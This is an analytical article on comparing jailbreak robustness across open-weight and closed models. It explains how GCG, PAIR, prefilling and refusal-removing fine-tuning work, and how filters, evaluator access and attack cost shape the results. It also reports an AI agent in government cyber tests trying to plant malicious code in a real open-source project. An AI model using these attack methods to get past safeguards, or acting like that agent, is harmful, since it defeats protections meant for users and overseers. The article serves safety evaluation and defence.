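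The scoring threshold can even change which level of access seems to help more. Replies received harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, and the table counts only the very harmful ones, which scored above 0.8. By that measure, GCG succeeds on 53% of requests to Llama 3 8B and PAIR on 33%. With a threshold of 0.5, which also includes moderately harmful replies, PAIR leads by 95% to 87%.

### Why can an attack with more access do worse?

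One reason is that searching through text is hard even with gradients. Besides the errors in the gradients, a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck even when it uses exact losses. Suppose a string has a loss of 5, replacing either its first or its second token raises the loss to 6, and replacing both lowers it to 1. A search that accepts only improvements will stop at 5. PAIR avoids this particular problem by rewriting the whole prompt, and its attacker model has already learned something about persuasion.

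Attacks adapted to a particular defence are much stronger than standard ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted general methods to 12 published defences and had success rates above 90% against most of them, though the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. They describe current gradient-based attacks as "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

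Limbach and colleagues also object to GCG's use of an agreeable opening as a proxy for a harmful reply. The Circuit Breakers model sometimes produces toxic gibberish, so an agreeable opening may lead to nothing useful. This objection explains less on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, where PAIR lost many more of its successes than GCG did when the threshold was raised. GCG's replies therefore seem to have been more harmful than PAIR's.

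Computing time may limit GCG too. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the researcher stopped too early, and the result understates the model's weakness. But more time doesn't always help. Limbach and colleagues found that GCG's progress levelled off early on Qwen2.5-7B, while IHO kept improving. The newer methods in *Claudini* showed that a better search can also find far more jailbreaks with the same computing budget.

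#### Training against one kind of attack

The largest reversal in HarmBench has a different cause. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 by repeatedly running GCG against it and updating the model to resist the resulting strings. For a prompt *x* containing such a string, the training minimised two losses (along with a third that kept the model useful):

L_away = −log(1 − P(t | x))

L_toward = −log P(refusal | x)

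Here *t* is the opening that GCG was trying to produce. If a string gives *t* a probability of 0.5, the first loss is 0.69, and lowering the probability to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01. The training therefore works directly against GCG's objective. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack its developers used in training, because the defence may have overfitted to it.

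Zephyr 7B comes from the same base model as R2D2 but had no safety training. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of requests to Zephyr and 5.5% to R2D2, a fall of 64 points. The success rate of hand-written templates fell by 52 points, so R2D2's training did help against some attacks that it hadn't included. It helped much less against PAIR and TAP, which adapt to the model's replies, and whose success rates fell by only 10.8 and 5.7 points.

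Masked gradients are a less likely explanation for R2D2. If masking were the only obstacle, strings optimized on other models should have worked better than strings optimized on R2D2 itself, but GCG-Transfer succeeded on none of the requests. This test is weak because the surrogates were Llama 2 and Vicuna models, and strings from Zephyr would have been more informative. Stochastic Few-Shot provides stronger evidence. It also tries to make a target string more probable, but it uses ordinary sentences, and it succeeded on 43.5% of requests. R2D2 seems to have learned to resist strings like GCG's but to have remained vulnerable to requests in ordinary language.

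### Which way does the bias run?

Gradient attacks can make an open-weight model look either more or less vulnerable than a black-box test would. The table below shows what a researcher would find by carelessly testing open-weight models with GCG and GPT-4 Turbo with PAIR, and what they would find by using PAIR on both. All success rates come from HarmBench, where PAIR succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

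| Open-weight model | Compared with GPT-4 Turbo, using GCG on the open-weight model | Compared with GPT-4 Turbo, using PAIR on both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 points safer | 23.7 points safer |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.5 points less safe | 20.5 points less safe |
| Orca 2 7B | 13.0 points less safe | 24.3 points less safe |
| R2D2 | 27.5 points safer | 15.0 points less safe |

Using GCG makes Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B look worse, in line with the usual objection. But it makes Orca 2 7B look better by 11 points and R2D2 by more than 42, enough to make R2D2 wrongly appear more robust than GPT-4 Turbo. The bias towards closed models is more common in this benchmark, because GCG beat PAIR on 16 of the 19 models. Subtracting a fixed amount from every open-weight model's score wouldn't correct for it, since the size and direction of the error depend on how well GCG suits each model.

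A low success rate for GCG is especially weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. The best available estimate of the success rate under full access is the highest rate any method has achieved, whether or not it needs the weights. For R2D2 in HarmBench, GCG reached 5.5% and TAP reached 60.8%, so the best estimate is 60.8%. This is only a lower limit, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later reached 100% with their adaptive attacks on a different set of requests.

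## Should a ranking remove differences in access or count them?

A ranking should remove differences in access if readers want to know how well each model's training resists attack. If they want to know how hard it is for a real attacker to get harmful help from each model as its developer released it, the ranking should count those differences, because publishing the weights can make an attack easier.

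If W(m, a) is again the worst-case success rate on model *m* under access *a*, and r_A and r_B are the access that outsiders have to models A and B as released, the two comparisons are

matched difference = W(A, a) − W(B, a)

as-released difference = W(A, r_A) − W(B, r_B)

Suppose the attacks in the earlier example of open-weight model A and closed model B are the best available. A is safer by 10 points in a matched comparison, but B is safer by 30 points as released, because outsiders succeed on 80% of requests to A with a direct attack and only 50% of requests to B with a query-only one. Ranking the models by their highest success rates gives the right order for the models as released, although it gave the wrong order for refusal training. If B's developer published the weights, outsiders' best success rate on B would rise from 50% to 90%. That rise should count in an as-released comparison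 but not in a matched one.

Averaging gradient attacks with query-only attacks measures neither quantity, since a real attacker would use the best attack available and not an average one.

An as-released comparison also has to include retraining, not just prompts. Anyone who downloads A can retrain it, which may well raise the attack success rate from 80% to nearly 100%. If the same is true of every open-weight model, success rates can't rank these models against each other. Researchers then need another measure, such as the attacker's time or costs, or what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

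### The case for counting access

Researchers can agree to attack every model through text alone, but real attackers can download an open-weight model, leave out its filters and train away its refusals. The developer can't take the copy back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside tests found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It couldn't have done this with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A prompt-only test would score a fault the same way in both models, although OpenAI can correct it only in GPT-4o.

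A small test of terrorist misuse shows how much the two comparisons can differ. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The organisation sent plain requests, with no jailbreaks, to 23 open-weight and four closed models. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, and Hadley concludes that the main divide wasn't between open and closed models. But two of the open-weight models were copies that third parties had modified to remove refusals and that anyone could download from public repositories. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

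#### What does "15 times easier" measure?

Some of the most direct evidence on how much time attackers save when they have the weights comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Xander Davies of the institute presented it in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). According to the written summary, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Davies doesn't give this number in the transcript, but he says there has been much less progress in protecting models when attackers can manipulate the weights. His measure is how long his team takes to break a model, which he calls "a pretty rough metric".

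The number probably comes from times that also appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month. Experts needed 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and 5 hours, or 15 times as long, for a well-defended closed one. The report labels the difference only as "+10x". A universal jailbreak here works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

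The 15 is therefore a ratio of working times. It doesn't mean attacks succeed 15 times as often on open-weight models. The institute made other comparisons the same way, and the ratios below come from dividing its times.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |
| Two providers' recent models, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
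| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | More than 42 |

The less well-defended of the two providers' models took only 10 minutes longer to break than the open-weight model. The figure of 15 compares an open-weight model with a closed model that was especially hard to break, so it isn't an average for closed models. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the models or say which kind of request it used in the open-weight comparison. It also had access to some closed models before their release or with safeguards that differed from the public version's, so outsiders might need more or less time. Novices would probably need far longer than the institute's experts.

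Time is a rough measure, but it can show differences that success rates don't show. The jailbreaks for the two systems released six months apart succeeded on 98% and 89% of requests, a difference of only 9 points, but finding the jailbreak took about forty times as much work for the later system.

More recent tests also suggest that open-weight models' safeguards do little to stop a determined user. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described its tests of such models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. The tests measured hacking skill, so they don't show how the models would respond to requests about weapons.

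#### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that tests of earlier releases relied too much on how often the released version refused, since attackers can change that version. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch, and carried out the attack on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

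They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its general capabilities. They also trained it to do as well as possible in biology using a web browser and in cybersecurity using practice hacking challenges.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A test of refusals would have recorded only the first result.

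Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and no version outperformed o3. The researchers concluded that releasing the model would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and OpenAI released it.

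The study measured capability under full access, so it can't show which model is harder to jailbreak. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had fully jailbroken it. If o3's safeguards work well in practice, gpt-oss gives attackers more additional help than this comparison suggests. The comparison with other open-weight models overstates that help, because the researchers didn't retrain those models and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them. OpenAI was also judging its own release, although it published reasons why its training might have fallen short of a real attacker's best effort.

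### The case for removing differences in access

An as-released score can mislead a developer who is choosing a training method. If a closed model scores well mainly because its API reveals little, a developer who adopts its training method may end up with a model that refuses no better than before. To choose between training methods, the developer needs to know how each one affects a model's responses to the same attacks.

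The weights also matter less when a company runs the model on its own servers. If a bank offers its customers a chatbot, they can only send it text, whether the model behind it is open-weight or closed. Someone who retrains a downloaded copy of the open-weight model doesn't change the bank's copy. An as-released success rate near 100% would greatly exaggerate how often the bank's customers could misuse its chatbot.

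Closed access may not last. Someone could steal the weights, or the provider could add an API feature, such as prefilling or fine-tuning, that makes attacks much easier. In the example of A and B, B would be easier to attack than A if its weights leaked. B's developer needs to know this when deciding how much to spend on protecting them.

These are good reasons to measure a model's own robustness, but a matched score still doesn't reflect every danger. A model that resists nearly all prompts may lose its refusals after a few hours of retraining. A matched score based on text-only access would count those refusals in full, even though an attacker with the weights could remove them.

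### Filters are a second difference

Timm and colleagues note that companies hosting a model usually add defences beyond its safety training. Comparisons such as HarmBench and the Safety Index therefore test some closed models with filters but open-weight models without them. This difference remains even when attackers have equal access to the models.

Filters and access often go together, but they are separate. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which assesses open-weight models for business use, recommends such layered protections. The developer of a closed model can switch off its filters for selected testers.

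The UK institute's jailbreak times suggest that safeguards aimed at particular topics can greatly slow attackers. On one model, a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The attackers had the same access in both cases, so access can't explain this thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes it to companies investing in protection against a small set of dangerous requests. Filters probably explain only part of the difference, because that investment can also include extra training, and topics with few harmless uses may be easier to defend.

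Suppose the same prompts succeed on 15% of requests to a closed service with filters and 40% of requests to an open-weight model without filters. The table shows which conclusions these results would support.

| Possible conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| These prompts work less often on the closed service than on an unfiltered copy of the open-weight model. | Yes. |
| The closed model has better refusal training. | No. Its filters may have stopped most of the attacks. |
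| The closed model would also do better if both had the same filters. | No. Without its current filters, it might comply more often than the open-weight model. |
| Keeping the weights secret caused the difference. | No. A company hosting the open-weight model could add similar filters without hiding the weights. |
| The closed model would remain safer if its weights leaked. | No. A thief could run it without the filters. |

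Turning the filters off instead prevents conclusions about the safeguards of the public products. In July 2026, the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3 shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they disabled the system-level safeguards of the closed US models so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks. But readers can't use these results to compare its safeguards with those of the public US products, because the testers had switched off part of the US products' safeguards.

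### What three readers need

The table extends the example of A and B to three readers. It assumes that B's provider runs filters and that a company considering A would add its own. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Model A (open-weight) | Model B (closed) | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only attack, no filters | 40% | 50% | A safety-training researcher |
| Direct attack, no filters | 80% | 90% | A safety-training researcher |
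| Query-only attack on the finished chatbot, with filters | 10% | 15% | A company deploying a chatbot |
| The best text attack on the same chatbot, including attacks developed on a public copy of the model | 20% | 15% | A company deploying a chatbot |
| Anything outsiders can do with the model as released | About 100% | 15% | A regulator |

#### A regulator

A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights needs to know what attackers could do with them. The 40% and 80% success rates on A would be poor guides, because an attacker could retrain the model until it refused almost nothing. This is probably true of most open-weight models, so the decision depends largely on how much harm A could help someone do once its refusals were removed. OpenAI designed its test of gpt-oss to measure this.

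Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before publishing the weights, and to report the results. He says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has done this. OpenAI's study is a counterexample, at least for removal by retraining.

Comparing a new model only with those already available can also make each release look harmless. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one adds little. The regulator therefore needs an estimate of the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

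The 15% for B shows only how well its provider protects that model today. The regulator also needs to consider how soon the same capabilities will be available elsewhere. In the institute's July 2026 comparison, the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

A government may need a different measure when it buys AI services. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making minimum safeguards a condition of public procurement. A government applying that condition is in much the same position as a company choosing a chatbot.

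#### A company deploying a chatbot

The company needs the success rate for the product it will run, with its own system prompt and filters. If it compares an unfiltered copy of A with B's filtered service, it will see a rate of 40% for A and 15% for B, and will probably choose B. With the company's filters around A, A's query-only rate falls to 10%, which makes A look like the better choice.

That test leaves out attackers who develop prompts on the public copy of A and then send them to the chatbot. The company's filters, system prompt or further training may stop many of these prompts, but probably not all. In the example, including them raises the success rate on A to 20% and makes B the safer choice. The company should therefore run a test in which attackers can send only text to the chatbot but can use any public weights to prepare.

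An early version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measured something close to what this company needs. It tested systems with and without attacks and reported a "resilience gap", the drop in the share of safe responses. The company would still have to look at the share of safe responses under attack. If one chatbot fell from 99% to 89% and another from 70% to 68%, the second would have the smaller gap but give almost three times as many unsafe responses under attack.

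#### A safety-training researcher

A researcher who has developed a new way of teaching models to refuse needs a matched comparison without filters. The cleanest way to do this is to train two copies of one model differently and attack both in the same way, so that the models differ only in their training. In the table, A does better than B on both tests without filters, but other differences between the models might explain part of its lead.

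The researcher also has to decide which level of access to hold equal. If the method is for closed models, resistance to text attacks may matter most. For open-weight models, the test needs to include retraining.

A jailbreak test can fail to show whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data has limited a model's abilities, because refusals can hide much of what the model can do. GPT-OSS-120B had about half as much biology-related training data as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, but when Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well on biology. A jailbreak test on the released models could have missed this. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported better results from data filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins, but found that fine-tuning might undo the protection.

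## How can open and closed models be compared on equal terms?

Researchers can compare open-weight and closed models more fairly in several ways. They can let every attacker see only the model's text replies, or use open-weight models to measure how much access to the weights helps attackers. They can also ask people with inside access to test the closed models, or compare what attacks cost instead of how often they succeed.

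### Limit every attacker to text

The simplest design is to run the same black-box attacks on every model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and FAR.AI's leaderboard both do this, but each covers only open models or only closed ones. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested both.

In one study, researchers used 22 open-weight language models to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first retrained all the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that none would refuse to write jailbreaks. The attackers used four methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP (based on persuasion) and Crescendo (building up to the harmful request over several turns).

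Each test used 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts per request, so one pair could require 5,000 scored replies. Every target had the same system prompt, and a judge not used in the attacks scored all the replies. When the researchers changed the judge inside the attack, the success rate over 25 attempts stayed about the same, so others can save money by using a cheap judge there.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, their typical curve for the attack success rate (ASR) is

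logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If both models score 50%, the curve predicts a success rate of 31%. If the target scores 80% and the attacker still scores 50%, the prediction falls to 4%.

A curve fitted only to the open-weight Qwen2.5 models came close to the measured success rates on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. This suggests that when every attacker is limited to text, the difference in capability explains much of the difference between open and closed models. But all those closed models were more capable than every attacker, so the comparison covered only the part of the curve where attacks seldom work. The Llama 3 models were harder to jailbreak than the Qwen2.5 curve predicts. Four early Llama models were so much harder to jailbreak that the researchers left them out of the overall fit.

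The curve also shows a problem with using one attacker for every target. A closed model may do well because it is more capable than the attacker, and may do worse once a better attacker is available. By the formula, replacing an attacker that scores 50% with one that scores 80% raises the success rate on a target that also scores 80% from 4% to 31%.

Results also depend on the attack method. Panfilov and colleagues found that PAIR and TAP did better overall, but PAP and Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Cisco researchers tested eight open-weight models through text alone. Single-message attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64.21% of the time. Google's small Gemma 3 1B ranked fifth in resistance to single-message attacks but first against attacks spread over a conversation.

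Researchers also have to equalise the attackers' resources. *Fair ASR* proposes giving every black-box attack the same number of calls to the target.

Even a well-run comparison of this kind gives only a lower limit on each model's worst-case success rate. Panfilov and colleagues note that attacks like theirs are typically less effective than white-box attacks, which researchers could also have run on the open-weight models but chose not to.

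### Measure the access gap on open-weight models

Researchers can also test an open-weight model twice. They first treat it as closed, using only query-based attacks and attacks transferred from other models, and then add attacks that use the weights. They publish the difference between the two results as the model's access gap.

The access gap should be calculated request by request. Suppose text-only attacks succeed on 40 of 100 requests and a direct attack, which requires the weights, succeeds on 50, with 20 requests in both groups. An attacker with the weights can use both methods and so succeeds on 70 requests, compared with 40 for an attacker limited to text. The access gap is 30 percentage points, although the success rates of the two methods differ by only 10. Both attackers should also be allowed the same number of attempts.

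Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG, PAIR and a set of jailbreak templates on the same nine open-weight models in *Risk Under Pressure*, though they didn't set out to measure access gaps. The table gives the success rates for five of the models on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten steps per attack.

| Model | GCG (weights) | PAIR (text) | Templates (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |
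| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with safety reinforcement learning | 67% | 75% | 83% |

GCG tied for the highest rate on two of the nine models but didn't have the highest rate alone on any. This is poor evidence about the value of access to the weights, because ten steps is a very short search for GCG. With 128 candidates per step, the program calculated 1,280 losses per request, compared with about 256,000 in the full search that Chao and colleagues describe.

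Researchers can't simply add a standard access gap to a closed model's score, because the gap can vary widely even between two versions of the same model. In Qwen3 4B, extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate by 23 points but raised GCG's by 31. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, which would do little against GCG's strings. Using one version's gap between GCG and PAIR to predict the other's would give an error of 54 points.

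Model size also affects the comparison. GCG's success rate was 26 points lower on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 than on the smallest version, while the templates' success rate was only 5 points lower. The leading closed models are probably much larger than any of these, but their developers don't usually publish the size.

Suppose researchers measure access gaps of 5, 10, 25, 40 and 60 points on five open-weight models, and the best text-only attack succeeds on 50% of requests to a closed model. If the closed model's gap is also between 5 and 60 points, its success rate under full access is between 55% and 100%. The five measurements raise the lower bound only from 50% to 55%, and the closed model's gap could still fall outside the range measured on the others.

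To test whether the gap between white-box and black-box results carries over from one model to another, researchers can set aside the white-box result for one open-weight model, predict it from the others, and repeat this for every model. If the predictions are usually within a few points, even across developers, it becomes more reasonable to make similar predictions for closed models. When a developer publishes the weights of a formerly closed model, researchers can check a prediction directly.

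The white-box tests take up most of the computing time. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to run ten steps of GCG on 200 requests, while the other attacks took an hour or less. A GCG search of the usual length would need about 200 times as many loss calculations.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also used an open-weight model, Qwen3 8B, as a stand-in for a closed target. GCG strings transferred from another model succeeded on 15% of requests. But they didn't report a direct attack on Qwen3 8B, so it isn't clear how much transferring the strings lowered the success rate. They also name Tulu 3 8B as the surrogate when describing the experiment but Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results. Comparing the 15% with another result requires knowing which is correct.

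### Let trusted evaluators use the weights of closed models

A developer can run a direct attack on its own closed model, or let someone else do so. This is the only design that measures how well such an attack works on the closed model, which is necessary to separate the effect of access from the difference between the models.

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading closed models mostly had to work from inputs and outputs. They argued that such audits miss a lot, because an auditor who has only text can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning, or try a latent-space attack, which alters the model's internal state instead of its prompt. Resisting latent-space attacks gives stronger assurance than resisting prompts, because these attacks can produce internal states that no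 prompt would.

Developers worry that auditors will leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under another proposal, auditors would build their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one.

That second arrangement would suit jailbreak comparisons well. Researchers could write a GCG test using a public model, and the developer could run the same code on its closed model and return only the success rate. The weights and any working jailbreaks would stay on the developer's servers.

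#### What access did evaluators get in 2025 and 2026?

Government institutes now get more access than ordinary customers, but the access they have described publicly mostly doesn't include the weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments' institutes access to the company's systems at various stages of development. OpenAI worked with the UK institute between May and August 2025 and, according to CyberScoop, provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed and access to its internal safety monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute described the access from both companies as "in-depth" and mentioned non-public tools and details of safeguards. With this access, testers can study a model and its filters separately, but they still need gradients to run GCG directly.

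Other evaluators often get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators were often limited to black-box access and had days rather than weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that one developer's longest continuous access for an outside tester lasted between two and three weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion.

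The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which roughly correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access but also cover how much information evaluators receive about the model. Their black-box level can include a version of the model without refusals or filters. A result from such a test would not be comparable with one from an ordinary customer's account, even if both were labelled "black-box".

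Voluntary access can also end. In 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, though the company said it was working to expand access. Testing with safeguards off is risky too. During the institute's earlier cyber tests, an AI agent with internet access tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations.

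A law could make access less dependent on companies' goodwill. The SAFE AI Act, proposed by two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives, would create federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI models. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as including civil penalties and strong government oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two rival bills would rely on independent organisations instead of government evaluators.

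An evaluator who works inside a company may still see only text, so the rules would have to specify access to gradients. They would also have to allow publication of results for named models. The UK institute's jailbreak times, for example, are for unnamed models, so nobody can attribute them to a particular model. And the evaluators would have to run the same attack, with the same budget, on the open-weight models.

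### Compare what attacks cost

A jailbreak counts the same toward a success rate whether it takes one attempt or a thousand. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. They plot the success rate against the average computation per request and report how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. If an attack doesn't reach that rate within ten steps, they record the required computation as infinite.

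Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. For a target with *N* parameters, the costs of one step are approximately

template attack: 2N L_reply + J

GCG: 131 × 2N L_prompt + 2N L_reply + J

where *J* is the cost of the judge. The 131 stands for 128 candidate strings plus a gradient calculation that costs about as much as three more. PAIR costs the same as a template attack plus the cost of running the attacker model.

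On Qwen2.5 0.5B, GCG needed 20 trillion FLOPs to reach 50% and the templates needed 8.2 trillion. On the 7B version, GCG needed 400 trillion, a twentyfold increase, while the templates needed 22.8 trillion, less than three times as much as before. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model offers strong protection against attacks that need a lot of compute but little protection against those that don't.

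Much of that twentyfold increase comes from counting FLOPs rather than steps. With the typical text lengths in the paper, a GCG step takes about 45 trillion FLOPs on the small model and 220 trillion on the large one, about five times as many, because every calculation involves more parameters. Only the remaining factor of four reflects a harder search. A larger model would look more robust on this measure even if attackers needed the same number of steps.

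Including the judge's compute inflates the figures for attacks that otherwise need little compute. In one template attempt on the 7B model, the judge accounts for about 32 trillion of the 36 trillion FLOPs, though a real attacker could read the reply instead of running a judge.

#### Does cost put different levels of access on one scale?

A comparison should include white-box attacks on the open model if the question is how hard each model is to misuse as released. Suppose that finding a jailbreak for an open-weight model costs $5 with a white-box attack and $40 with a black-box attack, and that a black-box attack on a closed model costs $60. Outsiders will use the cheapest method available, so a jailbreak costs $5 for the open model and $60 for the closed one. If the comparison allows only black-box attacks, the costs are $40 and $60.

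Outsiders can't compute the closed model's gradients, however much computing power they have, so the cost of a direct attack on it is still unknown. At the same prices, an attacker with the weights would pay at most $60, and possibly far less, because the query-only attack would still be available. If nobody has found a jailbreak, there is no known upper limit. Timm and colleagues' figure of more than $14,000 for the strongest models on their leaderboard is only a lower limit, and it doesn't indicate the cost of an attack with the weights.

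Outsiders usually can't calculate FLOPs for a closed model either, because they don't know its size. They can count queries or steps instead. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score of

1 − c (K / N)²

where *K* is the number of additional steps the attack took, *N* is the maximum allowed and *c* sets the size of the penalty. The lowest possible score is 0, which is also the score for a failure. With c = 0.5, an attack that succeeds halfway through its allowance scores 0.875. The formula rewards speed, but a GCG step and a PAIR step count equally if both attacks have the same maximum, even though they need different access and very different amounts of computing.

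*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate. If an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests, each success takes an average of 50 queries. *TRACE* then divides the effort per success by the equivalent figure for the same model without its defences, which shows how many times harder the defences make the attack. The ratio has no units, so researchers could in principle compare it across levels of access. However, outsiders rarely have an undefended version of a closed model to attack.

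Each unit of cost leaves something out:

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| FLOPs, used by Ehghaghi and colleagues | Human effort, API prices and the difficulty of getting the weights |
| Steps, used in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Differences in cost between one kind of step and another |
| Dollars spent on queries, used by Timm and colleagues | The work of designing the attacks |
| Expert hours, used by the UK institute | Computing costs, and how much longer a novice would take |

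A comparison that combined expert hours and access to the weights into a single measure would need a price for each. A closed model's weights have no legal market, so access to them has no obvious price.

### A reporting template

Researchers who can't fill every cell can still publish their results in a way that prevents invalid comparisons. Casper and colleagues concluded that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods, and the same is true of a jailbreak table. The example below uses the open-weight model A and closed model B from earlier, with some extra invented results. Its first part records the test conditions.

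| | Model A (open-weight) | Model B (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Original download, unmodified | Dated version from the provider's API |
| Test dates | 9–13 November 2026 | 9–13 November 2026 |
| Platform and account | The researchers' own computers | The provider's API, new paid account |
| API features used | Not applicable | None. The API hides token probabilities and rejects prefilled answers. |
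| Filters | None | The provider's filters on prompts and replies |
| System prompt | None | None |
| Requests and judge | 200 requests, one automatic judge | The same |

For every result, the second part gives the level of access and the model on which the researchers optimised the attack. The margins are 95% confidence intervals for sampling error. Each attack has the same budget on both models.

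| Attack | Access to the target | Optimised on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text | Each target, using its replies | 40% ± 7 | 50% ± 7 |
| Transferred GCG | Text | A third, open-weight model | 20% ± 6 | 30% ± 6 |
| Success with either of the two attacks above | Text | As above | 45% ± 7 | 60% ± 7 |
| Prefilling | Control over the answer's opening | No optimisation | 70% ± 6 | |
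| Direct GCG | Weights | Each target | 80% ± 6 | |
| Possible range for the best attacker with unmodified weights | Weights | Not measured | 88% to 100% | 60% to 100% |

Model B has two blank cells, for different reasons. The API rejects prefilled answers, so customers can't use that attack. Direct GCG could be run on a copy of the weights, but the researchers don't have one. The table should explain each blank in a footnote rather than fill it with a zero or a transferred result.

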